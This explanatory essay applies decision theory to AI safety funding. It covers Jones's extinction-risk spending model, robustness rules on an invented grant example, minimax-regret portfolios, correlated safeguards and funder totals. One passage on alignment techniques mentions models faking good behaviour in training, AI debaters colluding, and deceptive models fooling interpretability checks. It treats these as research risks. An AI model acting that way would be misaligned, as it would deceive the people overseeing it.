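The closest thing to a large computational test of AI safety spending comes from economics. Charles Jones, of Stanford's business school, studied how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He noted that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

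Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, links spending to risk with one formula:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that money could remove. N people each spend x, and α measures how effective the money is. As spending rises, the removable part of the risk shrinks towards zero, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. Because α is hard to picture, Jones sets it by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country devoted one year's GDP to the problem.

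Nobody knows these values, so he chose a baseline and a range for each.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without any spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

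At the baseline, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. More effective spending can lower the best amount. If a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best amount falls to 12.5%, because removing the risk takes less money. These results count only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline amount to 29.5%.

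Jones then drew values from the ranges 10 million times, treating every value in a range as equally likely, and calculated the best amount to spend for each draw. The average was 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of runs it was worth spending at least 1%, and in 33.1% it was best to spend nothing. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

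This isn't quite RDM. Jones finds a new best amount for each run, whereas a government has to choose one amount without knowing which run it is in. But his results can be read the other way round. A government that committed itself to 1% of GDP would be spending too much in 34.9% of the runs, and Jones shows where those runs lie. By his approximation, spending nothing is best when

(effectiveness of spending) × (years until the risk arrives) × (value of removing the removable risk) < 1.

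At the baseline, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were one-fifth as effective or the removable share were one-fifth as large. The investment therefore fails mainly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones found this region with algebra, but an RDM analyst would normally need PRIM to find it.

### When every run repeats one mistake

No trusted model links safety spending to outcomes. A critic can fairly say that running a bad model 10 million times only repeats its errors and makes them look precise.

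Jones's calculation seems to contain an error of this kind. By his baseline figures, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk, so the country would pay about four times what the added safety was worth. The formula appears to measure spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one year's. If both are counted in years, the first dollar spent at the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero.

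Safety spending could still be a good investment. The return grows in proportion to the risk, so at a risk of 5% the first dollar would buy about two dollars' worth of safety. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Counting future generations would also strengthen the case. But his claim that large spending is justified even at a 1% risk, for selfish reasons alone, looks much weaker than the 10 million runs suggest. Varying the risk or the value of life could not have revealed the problem, because every run used the same formula.

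The results also depend on the shape of the formula, which assumes in every run that the first dollar does the most good. At the baseline, spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years removes about 7% of the removable risk. Some safety investments may not work this way. If inspectors can visit only half of a country's data centres, a government that wants to cheat will use the other half, so the first half of the inspection budget might achieve almost nothing. In a model that assumed this, a small budget could be a waste even if a large one was an excellent investment.

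Defenders of RDM reasonably reply that the method is meant to handle this problem, because deep uncertainty includes doubt about which model is right. An analyst who varies the numbers but keeps one formula has explored only part of that uncertainty. The remedy is to run the same plan through several models and treat the choice of model as another uncertainty.

In the original model of the foundation's grant, companies fix most of the problems that the evaluators report. In a second model, they might fix an expensive problem only when the law forces them to. If the grant failed in 600 of the same 1,000 futures under the second model, compared with 300 under the original, the foundation would learn that its decision depends heavily on how companies respond to reported problems. Before committing itself for five years, it could check what companies did after earlier evaluations.

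Writing a model down also makes its mistakes easier to find. Anyone can check Jones's units, because he published the formula and the values he put into it. A funder who simply feels that safety research is worth the money also makes assumptions about risk and effectiveness, but nobody can inspect them. A simple model can also be useful. Torres Lahoz and colleagues describe an earlier study that used one to test a transport plan and found that the plan's success depended more on the economy and energy than on the transport policy itself.

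The reply has limits, because several models can all leave out the same thing, especially if the people who build them read the same papers and talk to the same companies. If every modeller assumed, as the British scenarios do, that use grows with capability, no run of any model would include a company that kept its best system to itself. Sharing a single model would save money, but it could make this problem worse, because foundations that might have made different mistakes would all make the same ones.

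RDM is also worth doing only when the funder has several options to compare and the links between actions and results are too complicated to follow without a computer. A foundation that can only accept or reject one small grant might do better to spend a few days working through five written scenarios. For a government dividing billions among evaluation, security and verification, building three or four rival models would cost very little by comparison.

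## Which measure of robustness should decide?

A funder who wants a robust investment has to define "robust", because the usual measures can rank the same options differently. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) explains when the measures agree or disagree, and tests that explanation on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. The measures can disagree even when there are only three investments and three futures.

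### Three investments, three futures

Suppose a foundation has money for one investment: evaluation capacity, alignment research on today's kind of model, or verification technology. Evaluation capacity does some good in any future. The alignment research helps most if progress is fast, because the first dangerous systems will then resemble today's. Verification technology is useful only if there is an agreement to verify.

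The foundation's analysts score how well the world goes from 0 to 100. All the figures are invented.

| Investment | Slow progress | Fast progress with racing | Fast progress with an enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Evaluation capacity | 74 | 26 | 68 |
| Alignment research | 71 | 32 | 66 |
| Verification technology | 70 | 20 | 76 |

Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, calls such a table a state-consequence matrix and treats drawing it up as a separate stage before applying a decision rule. This table assumes that the foundation can't divide its money and that its choice doesn't change how likely each future is. The second assumption is doubtful for verification technology, which might make an agreement easier to reach.

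Write v(a, s) for the score when the foundation chooses investment a and future s arrives. Under equal weights, also called the Laplace rule, the foundation treats all n futures as equally likely and chooses the investment with the highest average:

maximise [v(a, s₁) + v(a, s₂) + … + v(a, sₙ)] / n.

Under maximin, it compares only the worst result of each investment and chooses the best of these:

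maximise minₛ v(a, s).

The most optimistic rule, maximax, is the reverse. The foundation compares only the best results:

maximise maxₛ v(a, s).

Minimax regret starts from the gap between an investment's result and the best result available in the same future. The foundation chooses the investment whose largest gap is smallest:

r(a, s) = max_b v(b, s) − v(a, s); minimise maxₛ r(a, s).

Satisficing means looking for something good enough. Here the foundation might require a gain of at least t points over no investment in every future:

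v(a, s) − v(none, s) ≥ t for every s.

| Measure | No investment | Evaluation | Alignment | Verification | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50.0 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | Alignment |
| Worst score (maximin) | 20 | 26 | 32 | 20 | Alignment |
| Best score (maximax) | 70 | 74 | 71 | 76 | Verification |
| Greatest regret (lower is better) | 16 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Evaluation |
| Smallest gain (must be at least 4) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Evaluation |

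The best available scores in the three futures are 74, 32 and 76. The regrets are therefore 0, 6 and 8 for evaluation capacity; 3, 0 and 10 for alignment research; and 4, 12 and 0 for verification technology. Evaluation capacity has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best investment only when progress is slow.

The rules disagree because each uses different parts of the table. Every investment has its worst score in the racing future, so maximin uses only that column. Alignment research would still win if its scores in the slow and agreement futures fell to 33, which would be far worse than doing nothing. Cai (2025) reviews climate economics in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* and considers maximin often too conservative. Maximax has the opposite fault, since verification technology would win even if it scored zero in the racing future.

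The Hurwicz rule is a compromise between these extremes. The foundation picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express its optimism, then gives weight α to each investment's best score and 1 − α to its worst. Alignment research ranks first if α is below 0.67, evaluation capacity between 0.67 and 0.75, and verification technology above 0.75. The choice therefore depends on α, which the foundation could not determine from evidence about AI.

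### Should the score measure the world or the investment?

Maximin ranks alignment research first on outcomes but evaluation capacity first on gains, which the analysts calculate from the same information by subtracting the score for no investment. Evaluation capacity adds at least 4 points in every future, while alignment research adds only 1 when progress is slow and verification technology adds nothing in two futures.

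TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) lists conditions that a sensible rule might satisfy. One of them, bonus invariance, requires that adding a constant to every entry in a column should not change the recommended choice, since the foundation would get that bonus or penalty whatever it did. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate this condition. Equal weights and minimax regret satisfy it, because adding a constant to a column changes every option's average by the same amount and leaves every regret unchanged.

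Someone who uses maximin on outcomes can reply that the violation is deliberate. The racing future is bad whatever the foundation does, which is a reason to care most about points gained there. If the foundation compares gains instead, the mildest future can decide the choice, and alignment research loses because it adds little to a world that would reach 70 anyway. A government agency that must justify its budget in any future may have good reason to compare gains, but a foundation that exists to prevent catastrophe has a better case for comparing outcomes.

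The threshold matters as much as the choice between outcomes and gains. If the foundation required a gain of 5 in every future, no investment would pass, and if it required only 1, both evaluation capacity and alignment research would. Some fields have a natural threshold, but AI safety has no accepted one. Helgeson describes a stylised study of Boston's reservoirs in which the system had to meet all of the city's water demand with 95% reliability each year. Analysts could then divide possible climates into wet enough and too dry, but they lost detail because a climate that gave 94% reliability fell into the same group as one that gave 60%.

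A low threshold can also let in bad choices. If the foundation asked only for an outcome of at least 20, doing nothing would pass, even though evaluation capacity is better in all three futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) suggests treating the threshold as a minimum requirement and then eliminating any option that another beats.

### Rewriting the table can change the winner

Mathematicians have studied which conditions different rules satisfy since at least *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), written for RAND. One condition in the Delft slides, column duplication, requires that copying a column not change the choice. Equal weights fail this condition.

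Suppose an analyst divides slow progress into two futures, one with strict laws and one without, and every investment scores the same in both. This raises the weight of slow progress from a third of the total to half, although nothing about the world has changed. Evaluation capacity now has the highest average, 60.5, compared with 60.0 for alignment research and 59.0 for verification technology. If the analyst divides the agreement future instead, verification technology has the highest average, also 60.5. Any of the three investments can come first, depending on how the analyst divides the futures.

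Maximin and minimax regret don't have this weakness, because copying a column adds no new worst score and no new regret. Their results can change when someone adds or removes a future that differs from the rest. If the foundation decides that an enforced agreement is impossible and deletes that column, the greatest regret falls to 6 for evaluation capacity and 3 for alignment research, so alignment research becomes the choice under minimax regret.

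More strangely, removing a losing option can change which of the others wins under minimax regret. Suppose the foundation keeps all three futures, but the only team able to build verification technology turns its money down. Verification would not have won under minimax regret, but losing it lowers the best available score under an agreement from 76 to 68. Evaluation capacity now has a greatest regret of 6 and alignment research only 3, so the foundation switches to alignment research.

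The other rules in the table don't have this problem, because an investment's average score, worst score, best score and gain over doing nothing don't depend on which other options are considered. The difference matters in practice because funders draw up their own lists of options, usually from whatever proposals happen to arrive.

### Minimax regret and a century of farm research

*Agricultural research spending must increase in light of future uncertainties* (Cai, Golub and Hertel, 2017) uses minimax regret to study how much the world should spend on public farm research this century. In their model, the full benefit of research arrives two to three decades after the spending, so a government that is short of food in 2050 can't quickly fix the shortage by funding more research. Research on AI safety may have similar delays if the field first has to train people.

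They used five standard scenarios of population, income and climate. By 2100 the world has about 7 billion people in the least populous and nearly 13 billion in the most. For each scenario k they calculated the welfare G(k) that a planner could reach by knowing it in advance. They then defined the regret of a spending path I as

R(I, k) = G(k) − W(I, k),

where W(I, k) is the highest welfare the planner can still reach after committing to that path. The planner must fix research spending before knowing the scenario, but can adjust the use of land and other resources afterwards. The last step was to find the path whose largest regret was smallest.

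The regrets in the table are present values of lost consumption, in billions of dollars. The final column is the simple average of the five figures in each row, a measure Cai and colleagues did not use.

| Spending path designed for | Sustainability | Middle of the road | Fragmentation | Inequality | Fossil-fuelled growth | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 24 | 200 | 30 | 3 | 200 | 51 |
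| Middle of the road | 18 | 0 | 68 | 1 | 32 | 68 | 24 |
| Fragmentation | 80 | 33 | 0 | 29 | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| Inequality | 20 | 1 | 50 | 0 | 34 | 50 | 21 |
| Fossil-fuelled growth | 3 | 45 | 250 | 51 | 0 | 250 | 70 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 32 | 27 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 33 | 31 |

The worst mistake is to plan for a rich world with a small population and get a poor, fragmented one with 13 billion people to feed. The minimax regret path guards against this by closely following the optimal path for the fragmented world after 2030. Research spending starts at about $30 billion a year and grows by 4.2% a year until 2050, then more slowly. The path's largest possible loss is $33 billion, compared with $50 billion for the best path designed for a single scenario.

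In exchange for that protection, the minimax regret path loses between $27 billion and $33 billion in every scenario, so it is never close to the best choice. The path designed for the inequality scenario does better in three scenarios and almost as well in a fourth. If the other four scenarios are equally likely, the minimax regret path has the smaller expected loss only when fragmentation is more than about 50% likely. Cai and colleagues say that some scenarios, such as the middle of the road, appear more likely than others, but minimax regret does not use that information.

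### The case for "good enough"

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) argues that people may deceive themselves when they try to maximise expected value under severe uncertainty. It recommends robust satisficing instead, which means deciding what result would be good enough, then looking for the option that delivers it in the widest set of circumstances.

Mogensen and Thorstad trace the appeal of this advice to the worry that an option can be best on an adviser's preferred probabilities but terrible on others that the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose the foundation's adviser gives slow progress a 30% chance, racing 20% and an agreement 50%. Verification technology then has the highest expected score, 63.0. But if the chance of racing is really 60% and that of an agreement only 10%, verification adds 1.6 points over doing nothing, while alignment research would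 have added 8.1. By contrast, the philosopher John Broome advises governments setting climate policy to keep to expected value and do their best with the probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the decision to a vote. They treat each possible set of probabilities for the three futures as a committee member who judges the investments by their expected scores. Under the domain criterion, which Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, each member votes only for their favourite. Under robust satisficing, each member approves every investment that is good enough, and the one with the most approvals wins.

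If the committee has a member for every possible set of probabilities, all weighted equally, alignment research is the favourite of 43% of members, verification technology of 34% and evaluation capacity of 22%. But if members approve any investment with an expected gain of at least 4 points, evaluation capacity moves from last to first, with approval from 100% of members, compared with 84% for alignment research and 56% for verification technology.

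When members vote for a single favourite, similar policies can split the vote. If two teams offered nearly identical programmes of alignment research, they might split its 43% between them, and verification technology would win with 34%. Under approval voting, members can vote for both programmes. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a strong reason to prefer approval voting, because anyone can divide a policy into as many slightly different versions as they like.

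The argument works only if "good enough" has a fixed meaning. RDM's developers usually define it as low regret, partly because leaders want choices that won't look foolish beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad reject that definition because regret depends on which options are listed, which brings back the problem that appeared when verification technology dropped out. They also argue that a catastrophe is still a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Without alignment research on the list, verification technology's regret in the racing future falls from 12 to 6, although the outcome is still 20.

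A fixed standard for the state of the world changes the result again. If committee members approve of any investment with an expected score of at least 50, 76% approve of alignment research, 71% of evaluation capacity and 68% of verification technology. So evaluation capacity got unanimous approval because the earlier standard was based on gains. The version of satisficing that Mogensen and Thorstad think suits catastrophic risks would favour alignment research here.

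### Are the weights only hidden?

The committee's percentages depend on a choice to give every set of probabilities equal weight, even though robust satisficing is supposed to spare people from choosing probabilities they can't defend. The statistician Leonard Savage raised an objection of this kind, that anyone who assigns probabilities to sets of probabilities can use them to average the sets into one. Averaging the probabilities of the foundation's whole committee gives each future a probability of one third, which is the equal-weights rule that the committee seemed to avoid.

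Counting futures raises the same difficulty. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, in an early paper on robustness in planning, acknowledged that their measure was equivalent to expected value with equal probabilities if acceptable results count as 1 and unacceptable ones as 0. An analyst who prefers a grant that fails in 220 of 1,000 computed futures to one that fails in 300 is therefore treating the sampled futures as equally likely, even without saying so.

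Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, which is that the evidence about AI may be too thin to support any exact probability, even for an ideal reasoner. If so, no member of the committee is "correct", and the share of members who approve of an investment isn't the probability of anything. They doubt that this will persuade everyone, partly because researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that true ones exist. The reply also doesn't work for a count of futures, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

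The objection holds against any version that depends on counting futures, but not against requiring an investment to gain at least 4 points in every future, which involves no counting. Under that requirement, though, a single future can rule out an investment, so hardly any investment would pass in a study with 1,000 futures. The analyst would have to go back to counting or remove the futures in which investments fall short.

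Hidden weights do less harm if the foundation works out which beliefs would justify each choice on expected value. Alignment research beats evaluation capacity if the chance of racing is above 33%, and loses if it is below 25%. In between, the answer depends on how the rest of the probability divides between slow progress and an agreement. Verification technology can't beat evaluation capacity unless an agreement has more than a 33% chance. If every adviser puts the chance of racing at 40% or more, the foundation can discard evaluation capacity without settling on a figure. If their estimates range from 10% to 50%, the foundation's choice of rule decides what a probability estimate would otherwise decide.

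### Simple rules for a crude model

One can also defend simple rules while accepting that expected value would be the right guide for someone with a complete model of the world. Real analysts have to choose one of many crude models. The option that scores highest in a crude model probably does so partly because of the model's errors, so an analyst who picks it should expect it to do somewhat worse than its score suggests. Overfitting is a similar problem in statistics, where a model follows its data so closely that it reproduces accidents in them and then predicts badly. Mogensen and Thorstad note that, for this reason, simple rules that ignore some information can be more accurate than complex ones.

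The running example is vulnerable to such errors. Alignment research's average score is a third of a point higher than evaluation capacity's. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of five points, and the foundation knows nothing else about the two investments, the chance that alignment research's true average is higher is only about 53%.

Minimax regret and satisficing aren't necessarily safer, because the result of either can depend on a single score. If evaluation capacity scored 65 under an agreement instead of 68, its greatest regret would rise to 11 and alignment research would win under minimax regret. If it scored 73 under slow progress instead of 74, it would miss the required gain of 4 and no investment would pass the satisficing test. An average, by contrast, spreads the effect of an error over three scores. A simple rule protects against overfitting only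 if it ignores the unreliable parts of the model, but these rules ignore scores that aren't extreme or close to the threshold, however reliable those scores are.

Analysts could test the defence by building a detailed model, deriving many crude versions from it, and checking which rule, applied to the crude versions, leads to the best results in the detailed model. They can't yet test it against experience. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the long-run results of decisions made with RDM haven't arrived, so existing studies examine how decision-makers use and perceive its tools.

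*How robust is a robust policy?*, a study that applied five measures to European energy policy, recommends using several and looking at average performance separately from its spread. For the foundation, evaluation capacity adds an average of 6.0 points, with a range of 4 to 8, while alignment research adds an average of 6.3, with a range of 1 to 12. Alignment research's advantage comes mostly from the 12 points it adds in the racing future. If the true figure were 10, evaluation capacity would have the higher average, so the foundation might learn more by checking that estimate than by arguing over which measure to use.

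## When does spreading the money protect against being wrong?

So far, the foundation in the running example has had to put all its money into one investment. Under that constraint, evaluation capacity had the lowest maximum regret, at 8 points. If the foundation can divide its money, the mixture with the lowest maximum regret includes no evaluation capacity.

### The best mixture leaves out the best single investment

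Assume that returns are in proportion to spending, so half the money buys half the gain in every future. The foundation gives a share x to alignment research and the rest to verification technology. Its regret in each future is then the weighted average of the two investments' regrets:

- slow progress: 3x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − x
- racing: 12(1 − x)
- enforced agreement: 10x

Moving money towards alignment research lowers the regret under racing and raises it under an agreement, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

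12(1 − x) = 10x, which gives x = 12/22 = 6/11.

With 6/11 of the money in alignment research and 5/11 in verification technology, the greatest regret is 60/11, or about 5.45. Regret under slow progress is only 3.45, so it doesn't affect the answer.

Moving a tenth of the foundation's money to evaluation capacity would raise the greatest regret to 5.62, even if the foundation rebalanced the rest as well as it could. Evaluation capacity has regrets of 6 and 8 in the two fast futures, and the two specialised investments together have lower regret in both. The most robust single investment therefore may not belong in the most robust portfolio. A funder who judges proposals one at a time, and rejects any that does badly in some future, could reject both investments in the best mixture.

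*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a general formula for two options. If M(a) is the most by which option a can beat option b, and M(b) the most by which b can beat a, the smallest greatest regret is

M(a)M(b) / [M(a) + M(b)].

Alignment research can score 12 points higher than verification technology in one future and 10 points lower in another, so the best split between them has a greatest regret of 120/22, or 5.45 again. If a funder could choose only one, the lowest greatest regret would be 10, from choosing alignment research.

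The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends this kind of reasoning for public policy when the evidence fits several theories and a planner has no good reason to accept one of them. Splitting the budget balances two possible errors and limits the size of each. Here the errors are funding too little alignment research if there is a race and too little verification if there is an agreement. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that governments can't always split, because laws or norms may require them to treat everyone alike. A foundation choosing between research programmes rarely has that problem.

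The mixture is the best choice only if the foundation cares most about regret.

| Measure | Evaluation alone | Alignment alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest regret (lower is better) | 8 | 10 | 5.45 |
| Average score | 56.0 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Worst score | 26 | 32 | 26.5 |
| Smallest gain over no investment | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

If returns are proportional to spending, no mixture can beat the best single investment on any of the last three measures. Every dollar spent on verification is wasted in the racing future, so a foundation that wants the highest worst-case score puts everything into alignment research. Manski likewise finds that a planner diversifies under minimax regret but not under maximin. A claim that spreading the money is "safer" should therefore specify which risk it reduces.

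### Diminishing returns and minimum scale

Returns are rarely proportional to spending. A field's first few million dollars may pay for its best researchers, and later money for less promising ones. Suppose each investment's gain grows with the square root of spending, so a quarter of the money buys half the gain. A foundation that treats the three futures as equally likely would then give about 38% to alignment research, 34% to evaluation capacity and 27% to verification technology. Its average gain would be 10.2 points, compared with 6.3 if it put everything into alignment research. Under minimax regret, measured against the best possible division for each future, evaluation capacity again gets a share, about 26% of the money. Diminishing returns are a reason to spread money even for someone who is certain of the probabilities and doesn't care about robustness.

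A minimum useful scale has the opposite effect. The original mixture gives the verification team 5/11 of the foundation's budget. If the team achieves nothing with less than half, that share is just too small, and the greatest regret rises to 12.7. The foundation could bring the greatest regret down to 6 by giving the team exactly half. But if the team needed more than two-thirds of the budget, too little would remain for alignment research, and funding evaluation capacity alone would again be the best choice under minimax regret.

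Picking one investment at random is a poor substitute for splitting the money. A foundation could pick alignment research with probability 6/11 and verification technology with probability 5/11, which would keep its *expected* regret to at most 5.45. But all its money would still go to one investment, and its actual regret could be as high as 12.

Large funders do make some grants big enough to pass such thresholds. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest AI safety funder. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announces $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will expand rigorous alignment research. The money might have paid for dozens of small teams, but somebody would have had to find and assess them, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. Manifund, an open funding platform, made 234 grants in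 2025 from about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each. At that average, Coefficient Giving would need more than 6,000 grants to give away $160 million.

### Safeguards that fail together

Alignment research and verification technology are good to fund together because they do poorly in different futures. If the foundation instead divided its money between two alignment programmes with identical scores, its greatest regret would be 10 however it split the money.

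The same problem affects safeguards on a single AI system. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if both fail. If p is the chance that each fails and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the failures are independent, the correlation ρ is 0 and both safeguards fail in 1% of cases. If ρ is 0.5, both fail in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of cases. Adding the second safeguard then cuts the risk by less than half, instead of by 90%. An independent safeguard that failed half the time would be a better addition, because both would then fail in only 5% of cases.

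Adding more safeguards may help very little. If their failures are correlated only because of one weakness that appears 5.3% of the time and defeats every safeguard, then ten safeguards will fail together 5.3% of the time. A funder who paid for eight more safeguards after the first two would have reduced the risk by about a fifth of a percentage point.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far this applies to alignment research. They considered seven techniques and seven failure modes (conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing) and judged which techniques each failure mode threatens.

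Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, on ratings from another AI that follows written principles, or on supervision from a weaker AI. Dung and Mai found that these three share almost all their failure modes. Advances in capability threaten all three, because people can't reliably rate answers far beyond their own skill, and an AI that supplies ratings or supervision may be too weak to guide a new model if capability jumps suddenly. All three could also fail if models learn early in training to fake good behaviour, if judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it, if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations, or if later training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly.

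Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking good behaviour, but the debaters could collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. This avoids the risk of collusion, although a model that learned to deceive early might fool the researchers. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining the two. They also argue that funders should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

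These judgements come from two researchers who call their analysis exploratory, and their table and text disagree in places. For example, the table marks iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into parts for AI helpers, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, while the text describes both as risks. A shared failure mode also doesn't establish a correlation of 0.5 or any other figure. Early deception threatens both ratings by people and representation engineering, but a particular deceptive model might fool the raters and still be caught through representation engineering. The safest conclusion is that paying for all three cheap techniques buys much less protection than their number suggests, because they share a training process as well as a list of weaknesses.

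Dung and Mai leave monitoring, safety evaluations and governance out of their analysis, but expect them to be useful additions because they work so differently from the techniques it covers. A funder who wants projects that fail independently might do better to support one of these than a fourth training technique. But these approaches can also share a weakness. Evaluators who test models and inspectors who verify an agreement both need access, and a government that turns against outside scrutiny could deny it to both at once.

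### The field's portfolio and one funder's

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued that different teams should work from different assumptions because nobody knew how advanced AI would be designed. Some of the work would turn out to be useless, but a portfolio made it more likely that at least some of the teams would be right. This argument is about the field as a whole, so it doesn't follow that each team or funder should divide its own effort in the same way.

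Suppose the scores in the running example describe what $100 million from the whole field would achieve. Other funders have already given $80 million to alignment research and $10 million to verification technology, and the foundation has the last $10 million. The field's greatest regret is 8.5 if the foundation copies the ideal mixture and 8.0 if it gives everything to verification technology. The second choice protects the field better, even though the foundation's own portfolio looks reckless because all of it is wasted if there is a race.

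A funding gap can also exist for a good reason. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving from around May 2026, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. A grantmaker replied with several reasons why good groups remain short of money. Some want more varied sources of funding, some could use more money productively but not productively enough to compete with other grants, and some are waiting for Coefficient Giving's staff to look at them. A small funder does the most good by funding a group that is still waiting, and may waste its money on one that an informed funder has turned down, but it can't tell from outside which is which.

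Some gaps have no organisation to fund. The same post describes how Coefficient Giving identifies missing projects, such as technology for verifying agreements, and recruits founders for them. This work takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so it suits a large funder better than a small one.

To fill gaps, a funder also needs to know what other funders plan to support. Otherwise, two foundations might both pay for verification, or each might leave it to the other. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, lets funders share evaluators and split the cost of projects that several of them want. It could also help projects reach minimum scale, because four funders might together start a team that none could afford alone.

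### Where the money comes from and where it goes

The *AI safety funder bulletin* from mid-2026, the most complete recent count, gives these figures for the six largest funders, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
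| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

Five smaller funders add a few tens of millions. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the total in 2025 and expects to supply a little over half in 2026. If its staff misjudge a line of research, the error may affect most of the field's money, however many organisations receive it.

Many of these numbers are best guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview is double its total for the first half of the year. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving's private grants are missing; it reports $351 million for 2025, counting technical safety, security and the training of new people, and says it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The bulletin covers only grantmakers, so it leaves out what AI companies and government institutes spend on their own safety teams.

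A bigger problem for anyone looking for gaps is that the bulletin divides the money by funder, and no breakdown by kind of work seems to exist for the whole field. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants under AI and 7% under biological risks, but doesn't separate evaluation from alignment research. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorted the projects of four training programmes by research theme in December 2026, which gives some idea of where new researchers' time is going but not how much money goes with it. A foundation that wanted to know whether the field is closer to 80% alignment research or 50% would have to classify the public grants itself.

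The funders' incomes can also fall together. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that money for examining AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that older donors, including the main backer of Coefficient Giving, have also invested heavily in AI.

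Another person Chen consulted suggested that this may matter little, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. The running example partly supports this view, since no investment gains more than 4 points when progress is slow. But share prices can collapse while AI keeps improving. For example, Chen mentions that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's model, which would wipe out much of the money for safety without reducing the danger.

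## How much should go to short timelines and how much to long ones?

Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if a given future is the real one. In the running example, the best investment gains 12 points if companies race and only 4 if progress is slow, so the same budget can do three times as much good in the racing future. Leverage matters a lot for timelines because a funder has to decide how much to spend preparing for AI that transforms the world next year and how much for AI that does so in the 2040s.

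### Probability times leverage

The importance of a timeline is its probability multiplied by its leverage, meaning how much good a dollar does if that timeline occurs. Suppose the foundation thinks a dollar does three times as much good on a short timeline as on a long one, and twice as much on a medium timeline as on a long one.

| Timeline | Probability | Leverage | Importance | Share of importance | Share if short-timeline leverage is only 1.5 |
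|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 45% | 29% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 40% | 52% |
| Long | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 15% | 19% |

The short timeline is less likely than the medium one but more important. If the foundation halves its first leverage figure, the medium timeline becomes by far the most important, even though the forecast hasn't changed. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the probabilities than to the leverage.

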